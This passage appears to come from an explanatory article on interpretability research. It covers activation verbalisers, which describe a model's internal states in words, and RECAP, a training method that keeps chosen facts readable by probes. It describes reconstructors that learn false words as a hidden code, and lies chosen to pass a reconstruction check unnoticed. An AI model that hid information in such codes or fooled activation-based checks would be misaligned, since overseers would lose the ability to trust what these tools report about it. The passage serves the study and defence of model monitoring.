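A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if the score falls by more than 0.05, which means the reconstruction depends on that claim. Descriptions from a released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder scored 0.84 on average, but only about 2 per cent of their 1,517 specific claims were grounded. The 2 per cent figure is a lower bound, because the method is not very sensitive. A related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time.

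Hiding all the content words reduced the score to 0.04, so the reconstructor depends heavily on the descriptions as a whole, though usually not on any single claim.

Grounded claims can also be false. In Dingeto's artificial stories, one activation came from a text about Mia, a forest and a compass, but the verbaliser wrote that Mia was at the market with a mirror. Changing "market" or "mirror" made the reconstruction worse, so the reconstructor had learned to use the wrong words as a code. Such codes appeared in all five ordinary training runs. A reconstructor trained separately from the verbaliser mostly ignored them but still responded to true claims. The tests on Claude found no clear sign of a code. Dingeto's models were small and had closed vocabularies, so these results don't show how common codes are in large models.

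Dingeto's alternative, RECAP, trains the target model together with simple linear predictors that must read chosen facts from its activations:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta)+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\phi}\big(h(\theta),y\big).$$

The first term is the target's ordinary language-modelling loss. The second is the predictors' error on known facts $y$, weighted by $w$. Training updates both the target's weights $\theta$ and the predictors' weights $\phi$, so the target learns to keep these facts easy to read. In the artificial stories, new probes then read the chosen facts perfectly, new verbalisers reported them almost without error, and the codes disappeared.

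Dingeto also tried RECAP on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model. The facts to preserve were which of 64 chosen words had occurred recently in the text. AUC is again the chance of ranking a true case above a false one.

| Measure | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| New probe's AUC for the chosen words | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Share of the verbaliser's stated words that are true | 0.06 | 0.44 |
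| Share of the words present that the verbaliser states | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Probe's AUC for the verbaliser's true and false claims | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| The same, with lies chosen to keep the reconstruction score high | 0.51 | 0.95 |

The probe benefited more than the verbaliser, which still made false statements more often than true ones. The last row is the strongest argument for checking claims with a probe, because someone who edits a description can choose a lie that barely affects the reconstruction score, but they can't change the activation that the probe reads.

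RECAP trains the target to retain the text's content in its activations, so it doesn't need to assume that they already do. It does assume that developers know in advance what they will want to check and can include it in training. Dingeto found no benefit for words outside the chosen set. Most of the improvement was gone after 250 further training steps without the predictors, though applying their loss at every tenth step preserved much of it. RECAP increased the loss on ordinary text by about 0.01, too little to distinguish from zero.

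The chosen facts still come from the text, so RECAP doesn't provide labels for an unstated suspicion or a hidden aim. The target model may also store a fact without using it. When Dingeto replaced the activations that held the chosen content, the model's behaviour barely changed. A verbaliser trained on the results of such swaps would learn to report that the output stays the same, even though a probe could read the content almost perfectly.
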